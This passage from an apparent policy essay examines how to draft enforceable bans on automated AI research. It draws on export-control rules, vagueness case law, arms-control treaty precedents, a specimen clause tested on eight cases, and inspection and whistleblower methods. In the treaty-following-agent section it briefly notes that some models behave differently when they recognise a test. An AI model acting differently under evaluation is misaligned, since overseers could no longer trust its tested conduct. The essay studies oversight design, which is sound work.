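The US government recently gave the companies that supply these data centers a duty of this kind. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November rule from BIS, the export control bureau. Suppliers need a license to export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H100s. The total applies to a single data center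 or several "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads as a unified whole.

The rule also covers later changes of use. An AI research law should do the same, because a company can switch chips overnight from serving customers to running experiments. The test for linked data centers is less helpful, because two research teams can combine their discoveries by sending a file, without the fast connection that computers in separate buildings may need to train one model together.

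Know-your-customer duties require a supplier to check who its customers are. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register makes such checks a condition of some chip exports to China, to prevent unauthorized remote access. These checks work well when a law forbids dealing with particular customers, but a research ban forbids an activity, which a company that passes the checks could still carry out. The checks would still help a provider add up work split across accounts, because they can show that the accounts belong to one company.

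The companies that matter most both use and provide AI agents. OpenAI's researchers use OpenAI's agents, so no outside provider receives their requests, but the company rents many of its chips. A sensible arrangement would put the main duty on the developer and require chip owners to report large jobs, as a check on what the developer declares. Outside providers could have a lighter duty to link related accounts and answer a regulator's questions.

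### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building part of the restriction into the agent. A treaty-following agent would obey its user unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, it would look for relevant provisions, compare plausible readings and, if necessary, consult the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that chance exceeded a threshold, which the treaty might set.

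This approach suits general-purpose agents because the restriction would apply to any work they were given. It could also make a treaty easier to negotiate, since governments might accept less intrusive inspections if they trusted each other's agents to refuse forbidden work. The article mentions limits on "uncontrollably rapid automated AI research" as a possible subject for such a treaty.

The article focuses on agents that governments deploy and leaves private companies for later, although private companies do most of the research that a ban would target. It also notes that if the treaty covers only some agents, officials can evade it by sending forbidden work to another department's agents. Covering every agent that operates from a member's territory would close this loophole and bring in the companies, but it would be a far larger undertaking.

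Splitting a project into small tasks creates a more basic problem. An agent asked to sort a table has no reason to refuse. To recognize the larger project, it would need to know what other agents had done, possibly at other companies. The article suggests that agents could save computing power by consulting stored reasoning from similar cases. A shared record of requests might also reveal connected work, but it would contain the research secrets of every company involved.

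Agents could also worsen the effects of bad wording by following it literally. For example, Article VIII on the If Anyone Builds It website sets no minimum size for the gains it restricts. A prosecutor would probably ignore a gain of 0.1%, but an agent following the text would refuse to produce it, perhaps thousands of times a day.

It is also hard to verify that an agent is following the treaty. The article cites experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, in which language models correctly described how to identify unwritten rules of international law but had not used that method to reach their answers. Models can also change their answers after small changes in wording, and some behave differently when they recognize a test. Each government would need proof that the other side's agents still followed the treaty after inspectors left. Treaty-following agents are promising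 as an extra safeguard, but the developer should remain responsible if an agent fails to refuse prohibited work.

### Contractors, affiliates and other countries

A developer can also have someone else do the forbidden research. The phrase "on behalf of" in the structuring definition would cover a contractor that the developer pays. Neither that phrase nor the draft aggregation clause would cover a startup that invents a training method at its own expense and then looks for a buyer. The clause could be rewritten to count every agent-made method that the developer uses, whoever made it. The developer would then have to ask each seller how much of the work the seller's agents did, and for free software there may be nobody to ask.

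A 2025 export rule extended restrictions on listed companies to businesses they own. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* explains that the rule applies at 50% ownership or more and combines the shares of different listed owners, so a business owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another is covered. An exporter can break the rule without knowing that it applies.

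This proved difficult to apply. According to Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), no commercial screening tool could add up ownership across lists, and European privacy law or Chinese sanctions law might forbid companies from collecting the necessary data. The rule is set to return on November 10, 2026, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. Tracing ownership would be easier under an AI ban because there are few frontier developers, and a regulator could ask each one for a list of its affiliates.

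But a 50% ownership test would miss some of the closest partnerships in AI. After OpenAI reorganized in 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it and had contractual rights to much of its technology. A drafter could instead count research by any organization whose unpublished methods the developer has a right to use.

Research can also move abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so the draft clause includes the words "in any country". BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that sellers already need a license to export advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. A similar test based on the parent's headquarters would stop an American developer from escaping a ban by opening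 a foreign subsidiary, but its researchers could still resign and found a company in another country.

A treaty would have the same gap until enough countries joined. MIRI frames its draft as an agreement between the United States and China, with other countries joining later. Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* requires each member to set up an agency that keeps in contact with domestic researchers in nearby fields and penalizes those who do restricted work. A subsidiary in a country outside the treaty might not count as domestic, so the text should also cover foreign research that a member's companies control.

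Remote access lets a company use foreign chips without sending anyone abroad. BIS decided in January 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing power over the internet, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company that could not legally import the chips could therefore legally rent them abroad. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from evading the controls through data centers in third countries. BIS took almost 18 years to make this change, so an AI ban should cover remote work from the start.

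### When the anti-evasion clause is too broad

The easiest way to close all these gaps is to forbid evasion in general. Sanders and Casar's bill would penalize anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its pauses and prohibitions. A company that stops training at 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the bill's threshold, might be obeying the pause or circumventing it. If "circumvent" covers lawful conduct, no one can safely rely on an exemption, because a prosecutor can always argue that they used the exemption to get around the ban. Tax law is more tolerant. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court accepted that people may reduce their taxes "by means which the law permits", although it rejected the sham reorganization in that case.

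Structuring law shows that even a clause with a purpose test can catch the wrong people. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the tax service's inspector general, found that the owners had obtained the money legally in 91% of the 278 investigations where auditors could tell where it came from. Most of those affected were ordinary businesses such as restaurants, jewelry stores and gas stations. Investigators generally relied on the pattern of deposits and seized the money before asking the owners about it. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations for keeping their transactions below $10,000, but investigators apparently never checked most of these explanations.

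AI engineers would be exposed to the same mistake, because a long series of small changes is normal practice and also looks exactly like evasion. A narrower clause might read:

> No person may divide automated AI research for the purpose of avoiding approval that the undivided research would have required.

The anti-evasion rule would allow a team to make small changes because they are easier to review, but it would prohibit a manager from telling agents to keep every reported gain below 5% so that the company won't need approval.

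The drafter also has to decide which exemptions still apply when a company's projects are counted together. An exemption based on the kind of work, such as replacing a kernel with a faster one that gives the same results, should apply however often a company uses it. An exemption for small gains should apply only if the combined gain is also small. If the clause 
counted exempt kernels and bug fixes toward the total, a company that had made many repairs to its own software could be barred from making more.

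In October 2014 the tax service limited structuring cases to money from illegal sources, except in exceptional circumstances, and later invited about 1,800 property owners to ask for their money back. An AI regulator could avoid some of this trouble with an enforcement policy that requires staff to ask a developer why it divided the work, and to check the answer, before they stop a project or seek a penalty.

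## Making the wording enforceable and amendable

The wording of a ban matters even when an enforcement policy can soften a badly worded one, because the next administration can withdraw the policy. A precise limit, such as 10^26 operations, goes out of date as training methods improve. Vague wording, such as "greatly accelerate", lasts longer, but a court may refuse to enforce it. Before a court rules, officials could use it against a company they dislike and leave its rivals alone.

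### When American courts strike down a vague law

The US Constitution bars the government from punishing people under a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or so open-ended that it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a law that gave felons caught with guns at least 15 years in prison if they had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The law defined violent felonies to include any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barreled shotgun.

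Under the law, judges could not ask what Johnson had done with the shotgun. They had to imagine the ordinary case of his crime and decide whether it was risky enough. The justices had already decided four cases about this clause without finding a test that worked for the next one. In Johnson's case they gave up and held the clause void, because it was unclear how to measure the risk or how much was enough.

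The Court did not object to words of degree in general, and it had no doubts about laws under which a jury decides whether a defendant's real conduct created a "substantial risk". But it held that a few obvious cases don't save a vague law. In 1921 it had struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly have been unjust.

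Three years after Johnson's case, in *Sessions v. Dimaya*, the Court struck down a similar definition in immigration law by five votes to four. According to the opinions on FindLaw, the government argued for a more forgiving standard because deportation is a civil matter. The Court has been more tolerant of vagueness in laws with civil penalties, but four of the five justices in the majority considered deportation too severe for the looser standard. The fifth, Neil Gorsuch, doubted that civil laws should get a looser standard at all. Chemerinsky explains in *What Sessions v. Dimaya means for immigration law* that Gorsuch based the rule against vagueness on the separation of powers as well as fair notice. On this view, legislators can't leave it to prosecutors and judges to decide what is illegal.

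### Whether the words of S. 5493 would survive

The word "greatly" would probably survive a vagueness challenge if a jury only had to decide how much an agent had actually sped up one company's research. But the first precursor characteristic in S. 5493 is a capacity, so the jury would also have to imagine what the agent could do with tools, chips and colleagues that the bill doesn't specify. Jurors would be unsure both how to measure the speed-up and how much is enough, which looks a lot like the problem in Johnson's case.

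The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence makes this worse. The justices asked how remote an injury could be from possessing a shotgun and still count, and a jury would have to answer a similar question about a machine nobody has built.

Prosecutors can fairly reply that the AI system exists and experts can test it, unlike an imaginary burglary. A charge against a company whose own tests showed a fivefold speed-up might well succeed, but one based on a factor of 1.7 seems much more doubtful.

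S. 5493 doesn't depend on the term "recursive self-improvement", but Casar's "skinny bill" might. If that bill left the term undefined, a court could strike down the ban or narrow it. In 2010 the Supreme Court narrowed a fraud law about "the intangible right of honest services" to bribes and kickbacks, which nearly everyone agreed it covered. A court could likewise limit recursive self-improvement to its strictest sense, and the ban would then be valid but wouldn't apply to anything companies do today.

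### What an engineer would have to know

Reason points out that the prison terms in S. 5493 would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Under the Model Penal Code, people act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is merely negligent.

Suppose an engineer asks AI agents on Friday to find out why a training run keeps crashing. By Monday they have fixed the crash and, without being asked, replaced the optimizer with one that needs a third less computation. A purpose or knowledge test normally wouldn't cover her, because she neither wanted nor expected a new optimizer. Under a recklessness test, the result would depend on what she had noticed before. A jury could convict her if the agents had twice changed training methods without permission and she had left their access unchanged,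 but it probably wouldn't if she had limited them to the files that handle crashes.

S. 5493 applies to systems, not discoveries, so the new optimizer would mainly be evidence of what the agents can do. On Friday the engineer could honestly have thought of them as ordinary coding tools, but by Monday she knows they can improve training, so running them again that night might be reckless deployment. This gives engineers a reason not to read their agents' results. A recklessness standard therefore needs a duty to review agents' work and protection for people who promptly report what they find.

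When a statute defines a serious crime without mentioning a mental state, courts usually require proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the conduct illegal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that a man knew his rifle could fire automatically. Congress can choose a lower standard, as S. 5493 would, but that is harsh in AI cases because a model's abilities are much harder to discover than a rifle's.

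Requiring knowledge also makes a loose definition easier to defend against a claim that it is too vague. An American drug law covers substances "substantially similar" to certain listed drugs, so that chemists can't evade it by slightly changing a molecule. In *McFadden v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a dealer must know that the substance is illegal or know the features that make it so, and it thought this requirement reduced any vagueness. A ban on AI training methods "substantially similar" to listed ones might survive if it also required knowledge.

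The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders refers to a "corporate death penalty," which could mean dissolving a company or revoking its right to operate. A statute would have to specify which, because the rule against vagueness also applies to laws that set sentences.

Other AI bills use milder penalties. LegisLetter reports that S. 2938, the bill on federal testing, would impose a fine of at least $1 million a day on anyone who deploys an advanced system without complying. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause "intentionally or recklessly", provided they had also published a safety protocol.

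It would be sensible to fine companies for crossing a measured threshold, regardless of intent, and to reserve prison for people who knew that a regulator had forbidden the work or who lied to the regulator. Few engineers would then go to prison for unintentional violations. But the fines would need to be large. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which a frontier company might be willing to pay for a lead over its rivals.

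### How governments interpret an undefined treaty term

When the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words doesn't settle a dispute, governments look at the treaty's purpose, its other articles, and what the members have done since signing. If the meaning is still unclear, they can consult the negotiation records.

Suppose a treaty forbids "recursive self-improvement" without defining it. A government that wanted its companies to keep using coding agents would point out that every member had allowed this for years without objection. A stricter government would cite the preamble on preventing an intelligence explosion. If the treaty had English and Chinese versions, both would normally have equal authority, but the term might not mean quite the same thing in each.

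### Where research ended and development began

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted a new technology but not research on it. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty did not define "develop", and the Russian text used a verb closer to "create". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that development began when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing. One reason for this dividing line was that satellites could detect a field test but not an indoor experiment.

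The line became important after 1983, when President Reagan announced a missile defense program based partly in space. In 1985 his administration decided that the treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based defenses using new technology such as lasers. It relied on a statement attached to the treaty, in which the two governments agreed to discuss limits on defenses using "other physical principles" if anyone created them. Senator Sam Nunn studied the secret negotiating record and rejected this reading in 1987, and Congress refused to fund tests that depended on it. The Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993.

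The dispute also damaged other negotiations. At Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would keep work on space-based defenses in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

An AI treaty can't copy Smith's dividing line, because AI research never has to leave the building. The closest equivalent is the point at which a company moves a method from small experiments into a large training run, which inspectors have some chance of detecting. An AI treaty should also specify which rule applies to methods that nobody has invented yet. The missile treaty promised discussions about new technologies, and each side could argue that its preferred rule applied in the meantime.

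### The test ban and very small explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Early in the talks, the United States wanted to allow explosions equal to about four pounds of TNT, and France wanted to allow a few hundred tons. The nuclear powers eventually agreed to allow none, but the negotiators deliberately left "nuclear explosion" undefined.

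American officials interpret the treaty as banning any test that sets off a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not following this standard, which Russia denied. The treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about a kiloton, or a thousand tons of TNT. It can often detect much smaller ones, but it could easily miss one equal to a few kilograms of TNT. The treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, which it still hasn't done.

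A treaty that banned all automated AI research would be simple to state but hard to check. Many new training methods need only a few chips to develop, so one government could spend years suspecting another of cheating without being able to prove it. A numerical threshold would exempt the smallest experiments to make the rest easier to inspect.

Thresholds cause disputes too. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding that limit. The two governments disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's size from distant earthquake sensors. In 1988 they measured explosions at each other's test sites, which helped them agree on stronger verification rules. AI inspectors from two countries could similarly measure the efficiency of the same training method before arguing about whether either side had crossed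 a limit.

### Who can change a definition, and how quickly

Some existing procedures can change a definition within about a year, but others take far longer.

| Procedure | Who decides | Speed | Main safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research Controls division in MIRI's draft treaty | The treaty's technical officials | Article VIII sets no deadline | Each member sends a representative, and changes follow a process in Article III |
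| Schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention | The members, after advice from the Executive Council | About a year if nobody objects | Any member's objection can force a vote |
| Wassenaar lists | All members, by consensus | Once a year, plus time for national rules | Every member has a veto |
| American agency rules | An agency, within limits set by Congress | Often a year or more, but weeks in an emergency | Public comment and court review |

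The division proposed in MIRI's draft treaty would be the most flexible. Article VIII, on the If Anyone Builds It website, lets it clarify the boundaries of Restricted Research, answer researchers' questions, and modify the definition "in response to changing conditions". An official in a hurry could avoid the safeguards on modifying the definition by calling a change a clarification. Giving members a set period to challenge clarifications would help prevent this.

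New international definitions would not automatically become American law. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the members of an ozone treaty were not by themselves enforceable in American courts. Congress would therefore need to authorize an agency to turn each change into a domestic rule. A new criminal rule also can't apply to what people did before it took effect.

The chemical weapons treaty avoids much of this difficulty by keeping its ban separate from its lists. Its main text forbids any toxic chemical that doesn't serve a permitted purpose, and the lists, called schedules, mostly determine what members must declare and what inspectors may check. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The treaty already banned this use, but Novichoks weren't on the schedules. Members voted to add them in November 2019, the first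 change to the schedules since the treaty entered into force in 1997. Even under the simplified procedure, the change didn't take effect until June 2020, 27 months after the attack, partly because governments first had to draft and negotiate their proposals.

The Wassenaar process is slower to correct mistakes, as the repair of the intrusion-software entry showed. It also requires every member's agreement, which became much harder to get after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States and several allies adopted their own controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment without waiting for consensus. An AI treaty in which China and the United States both had vetoes could deadlock in the same way, so it should specify that an old definition stays in force until the members agree on a new one.

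An American agency can act faster than a treaty body, but its authority has to be clear. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what statutes mean. If Congress wrote only "greatly accelerate", an agency could read this as a factor of two, but a court could choose three. If Congress expressly told the agency to set the factor, the court would check only whether the agency had stayed within its authority and given good reasons.

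Drug law lets the government ban a new drug after 30 days' notice to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban lapses after two years unless officials extend it for a third year or make it permanent. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of this procedure in 1991, even though violating such a ban is a crime. Congress could let an AI agency temporarily restrict a newly discovered training method in the same way. It should also let companies challenge the order in court immediately, so that nobody has to violate it and risk prison to find out whether it is lawful.

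These procedures work best if the ban stays in the statute or treaty and officials can revise the lists and thresholds. The chemical treaty's approval procedure, in which silence counts as consent, would suit routine updates, and the temporary order would suit surprises.

### Advance rulings, licenses and expiry dates

Advance rulings, like those Junger obtained on his encryption programs, would help companies that are unsure about a project. The Supreme Court has suggested that access to such a procedure can make a vague business regulation easier to uphold. The rulings should bind the government if the company described its project honestly, and the regulator should publish summaries so small laboratories can learn from them.

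Companies may still be reluctant to ask for advance opinions. The US Justice Department has offered them on the law against bribing foreign officials since 1980. It promises an answer within 30 days but has issued only about 60 opinions. A company that asks has to reveal its plans and may invite an investigation. AI companies would also worry about their trade secrets.

A license gives its holder more certainty. It can specify the agents, the number of chips and the kinds of changes allowed, and the regulator can update those terms without amending the law. But the law still has to define who needs a license or, under the bill by Sanders and Casar, a charter. A compute threshold is good enough for that, since a mistake would mean unnecessary paperwork rather than a prison sentence. The bigger danger is favoritism, because an official could punish a company by refusing it a license, even without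 a vague criminal law. Deadlines, written reasons and appeals would make that harder.

Expiry dates make legislators revisit a definition. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the testing program in S. 2938 would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the length of tasks that AI agents can finish kept growing at its recent pace, it would increase about 4,000-fold in that time, so a definition would need review much sooner.

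Some proposals would lift their restrictions when a condition is met rather than on a set date. The pause in S. 5493, as Stan describes it, might never end if Congress refused to fund the new department. *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes Khanna's proposed ban as temporary, but it could also continue indefinitely. This matters to people who would accept only a temporary pause. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country.

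A fixed date has the opposite weakness, because the ban can lapse before anyone has solved the problem. The US federal assault weapons ban ended in 2004, after ten years, when Congress failed to renew it. An AI company that expected the same could wait for the ban to expire. A drafter could avoid this by putting short expiry dates on the lists and thresholds and a much longer one on the ban. If officials missed a deadline, the old thresholds could stay in force for six more months, but only for imposing fines.

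## Testing a draft clause on cases and evidence

A ban with adjustable thresholds must still produce sensible results when applied to real projects, and inspectors must be able to prove the facts it depends on. The clause below is illustrative and does not come from any bill or treaty.

> *Specimen clause (illustration only)*
>
> 1\. If a covered developer's autonomous research on training methods, data or tasks improves training efficiency by more than 50% in 12 months, the developer must stop that research and report it. It may not resume the research, or use the results in a training run of more than 10^26 operations, without the regulator's approval.
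>
> 2\. A covered developer is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or is preparing to. Its affiliates and contractors, in any country, count as part of it.
>
> 3\. Research is autonomous if AI agents run the experiments, unless a named person wrote the specific question and repeated the main comparison. The developer must keep records that prove this.
>
> 4\. Paragraph 1 does not apply to (a) changes that give the same results as the old code, (b) repairs that make code match a description that existed before anyone found the fault, (c) tests of what a model can do, or (d) safety research in which agents pursue a score that the regulator has approved.
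>
> 5\. All gains from the same 12 months count together. Gains from (c), (d) or outsiders' agents count if the developer uses them in a training run of more than 10^26 operations. Gains from (a) and (b) never count.

Under paragraph 1, research may begin but must stop when it reaches a specified measured gain, like the growth limit in the Wuhan virus grant. The definition of a covered developer leaves out hospitals, students and most companies. The autonomy test requires two pieces of human work, because a person can approve a plan in seconds. The exemptions protect routine engineering, evaluation and safety research. The last paragraph keeps a developer from splitting one large gain into many small ones.

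The 50% limit is stricter than it may look. If efficiency triples each year, an often-cited rate, a company whose agents did all its research would reach the limit in about four and a half months, since 3^0.37 is about 1.5.

### Eight cases

The table compares the specimen clause with three simpler rules. The capability-based rule forbids anyone to use a system that can do AI research. The purpose-based rule forbids research meant to make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The output-based rule forbids any project that increases the chip-time efficiency of training a model by more than 50%. Every case involves the same strong general-purpose agent, and the first four take place at a frontier developer.

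| Case | Specimen clause | Capability-based rule | Purpose-based rule | Output-based rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer's agent fixes a training bug | Lawful if an earlier description shows the fault | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful if the fix saves enough |
| Agents search for faster kernels overnight | Lawful if the results stay the same | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful unless the gain is very large |
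| Agents design training tasks for the next model | Lawful until the year's gains pass 50% | Unlawful | Unlawful | Depends on the benchmark |
| Agents do alignment research | Lawful with an approved score | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful if they happen to find a large gain |
| An outside evaluator draws out a model's abilities | Lawful | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful if the model finds a large gain |
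| A university runs a small automated search | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful if it studies general-purpose models | Lawful unless the gain is large |
| A compiler company improves a general tool | Lawful | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful if AI training speeds up enough |
| A private user asks an agent to improve an open model | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful if the gain is large |

The capability-based rule gives the same answer in all eight cases because it depends only on the agent. It would even stop the evaluator whose tests show which systems the rule covers. The purpose-based rule is stricter than the specimen clause in the cases involving kernels, training tasks, the university and the private user. Under the output-based rule, people often can't know whether a project is lawful until they finish it.

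Some of the lawful answers depend on details. An evaluator hired by a frontier developer is a contractor, so it needs exemption (c). The university's search could resemble one at Shopify described in *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026). Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, let an agent work overnight on an AI model that used company data, and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments. The clause would not apply to Shopify unless the company trained, or prepared to train, a frontier model.

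### Agents that design training tasks

Suppose a company tells its agents to write 100,000 practice tasks, such as software bugs to fix, try them on a small model and keep the ones that help most. This is autonomous research under the specimen clause, because the clause covers tasks and no person wrote a specific question or repeated a comparison. It counts even though nobody changes the optimizer and a manager might think of the work as producing content.

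The result is hard to measure because the gain depends on the benchmark. The new tasks might halve the computation needed to reach 60% on a programming test, which would require the company to stop, but make no difference on other tests. If a model never reaches 60% with the old tasks, there is no old figure to compare with the new one. A regulator could average the gains over a fixed set of benchmarks, but the company could then have its agents write tasks for skills that the benchmarks don't cover.

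A drafter could regulate the tasks directly. Scher suggests limiting how much training data AI systems generate, which models may generate it, or what subjects it covers. A limit on subjects seems better than a limit on quantity, which would catch many harmless exercises. The obvious subject to restrict is AI research, since a model that practices improving other models will be more useful in the next round. The clause could require approval for agent-written tasks on AI research, whatever the measured gain.

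### Alignment research with a useful by-product

Suppose the regulator lets agents try to raise a score for how often a model admits it doesn't know something. After 300 experiments, they find that a new optimizer raises the score most, and that it also makes the model learn everything else faster. The agents stayed within the approved project, so the research is lawful. If the company wants to use the optimizer in its next frontier model, the optimizer's gain counts toward the year's total. A gain of 1.3 from the optimizer and 1.2 from the company's other autonomous research multiply to 1.56, so the company needs approval, although neither gain would require it alone.

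A safety team has no particular reason to measure how a new method affects training efficiency, and until someone does, the company can truthfully say it doesn't know the gain. The clause should therefore require that measurement before a company uses any new method in a large training run.

The case also exposes a loophole in paragraph 3. Once the agents have found the optimizer, an engineer can write a specific question, such as whether it works on larger models, and repeat the comparison herself. Her work then looks like human research, and the company could leave the gain out of its total. The same method would work for discoveries outside safety research. To close the loophole, the drafter could require the person to write the question before the agents run their first experiment on the idea. Dated logs would show which came first, unless she heard the agents' idea in conversation.

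### A private user and an open model

Suppose a private user downloads an open model, rents a few chips and tells an agent to keep improving the model at programming. The specimen clause doesn't apply, which seems right for a single user. Scher expects researchers with few resources to make progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a completely new approach.

A crowd of users is harder to dismiss. According to VentureBeat, an agent in the system that Karpathy published changes a training script and trains a model, typically for five minutes on one chip. If the model's predictions improve, the agent keeps the change, and otherwise it goes back to the previous version. The agent completed 126 experiments in one night. Kahn reports that the training code was only 630 lines long and that Karpathy wants many agents to collaborate like "a research community". If 10,000 people each ran 126 experiments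 a night, they would complete 1.26 million, and they could publish whatever worked.

None of these people would be a covered developer. Their gains would count only if a frontier developer used them in a large run, and the developer might not be able to tell which gains came from agents. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because any limit low enough to cover a five-minute training run would also cover classroom exercises. But agents that collaborate probably need someone to run a server where they can post results. A drafter could treat the server's operator as a covered developer once the combined computation passed a set amount. This would still miss people who only publish their files, but that gap seems acceptable if the drafter is mainly worried about frontier companies. A drafter who thinks any rapid progress is dangerous would need something closer to MIRI's ban on the research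 itself.

### The evidence that each definition needs

To apply a capability-based rule, inspectors need the model and a reliable way to test it. In its March 2026 summary of verification methods, MIRI warns that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and that a developer might submit a weaker model in place of the real one. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that Fist and colleagues describe, would require a report on an internal model that, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Evidence of this would be easier to get, because an inspector could look for it in logs of what the model has already done. But a company could argue that its staff had prompted everything useful the model did.

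A purpose-based rule requires evidence of what people intended, mostly from messages, budgets and interviews. Scher's list of methods includes polygraphs, which the CIA and the National Security Agency require for their staff. Scientists have not established that these tests are reliable, so a failed test could at most prompt further investigation.

Applying an output-based rule requires the old code, the new code and enough chips to repeat the comparison. The specimen clause also requires evidence of who directed the research.

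| Part of the clause | Best evidence | What an inspector has to take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered developer and large run | Chip-use records | That the company has no secret data center |
| Autonomy | Agent logs and approval records | That the named person understood the question and checked the result |
| 50% gain | Code history and repeated training runs | That the company kept all its old methods |
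| Exemptions | Old and new code, dated descriptions, the agents' instructions | That staff did not pass on ideas informally |
| Combined gains | Code history and suppliers' records | That the list of affiliates and suppliers is complete |

Chip-use records are the strongest evidence here, because a run of 10^26 operations occupies thousands of chips for weeks. The autonomy test relies most on trust, because a log can prove when an engineer submitted a question but not that she thought of it herself.

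Fist and colleagues list figures that would help an inspector decide which projects to examine. These include how often people review or intervene in each type of task, and how much computation a company uses for experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. They want companies to publish such figures voluntarily and oppose a legal duty to do so. Voluntary publication may be enough for researchers studying automation, but a regulator enforcing the specimen clause would need a right to the figures and the records behind them.

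Dated records are also easy to fake unless the company commits to them when they are made. Scher mentions a signed ledger of a company's code. The company would record a cryptographic fingerprint of each file when staff or agents created it, and any later change to the file would change the fingerprint. If the ledger also covered descriptions and agents' instructions, the company could use it to prove that a description existed before anyone found a bug, or that an engineer's question came before the experiments. But the company could not use it to prove that it had recorded everything.

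### Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers

Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty is mostly about monitoring people. It lists three possible methods: interviewing researchers who used to work on restricted subjects or now work on related ones, tracking where such researchers are employed, and placing auditors inside organizations whose work is hard to tell apart from forbidden research. In the November 2025 version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China conduct the interviews and supply the auditors, and a researcher's home country may supervise an interview to prevent misconduct. The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives these jobs to the treaty's own agency. It also allows monitoring of researchers' "whereabouts", which would be hard to reconcile with many countries' privacy laws.

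The plan seems feasible because so few people do frontier research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of the field. An agency could plausibly keep in touch with 5,000 people, but not with millions.

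Embedded auditors have a good precedent. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company could ask an engineer to explain a question the engineer supposedly wrote, which would test the autonomy records better than reading them. Outside inspectors are harder to rely on. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member country, but no member has ever done so.

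Automation weakens Article IX, because AI agents have no employment record to track. Scher points out that most AI research still needs both experts and chips, but once AI systems are good enough at research, it will need only the chips. A company could then replace a laboratory of 300 people with 10 managers and many agents. Inspectors would have fewer people to interview, and fewer people would know enough to report a violation.

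This matters because Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. Beri (2026) examined past whistleblowing cases and found that more than 90% of whistleblowers were insiders. At least 87% reported wrongdoing for apparently moral reasons, and only 13% reported anonymously. Whistleblowers suffered retaliation in 57% to 67% of cases. These figures exclude people who stayed silent, so they don't measure how often insiders speak up.

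Money and protection might persuade more of them. Scher cites an American program that gives people who report securities violations 10% to 30% of the money regulators collect and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Article X of MIRI's November draft protects suppliers, contractors and relatives as well as employees. Reports from suppliers could be especially useful once a laboratory has few staff, since somebody still has to deliver and repair the chips.

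### Monitoring chips without revealing secrets

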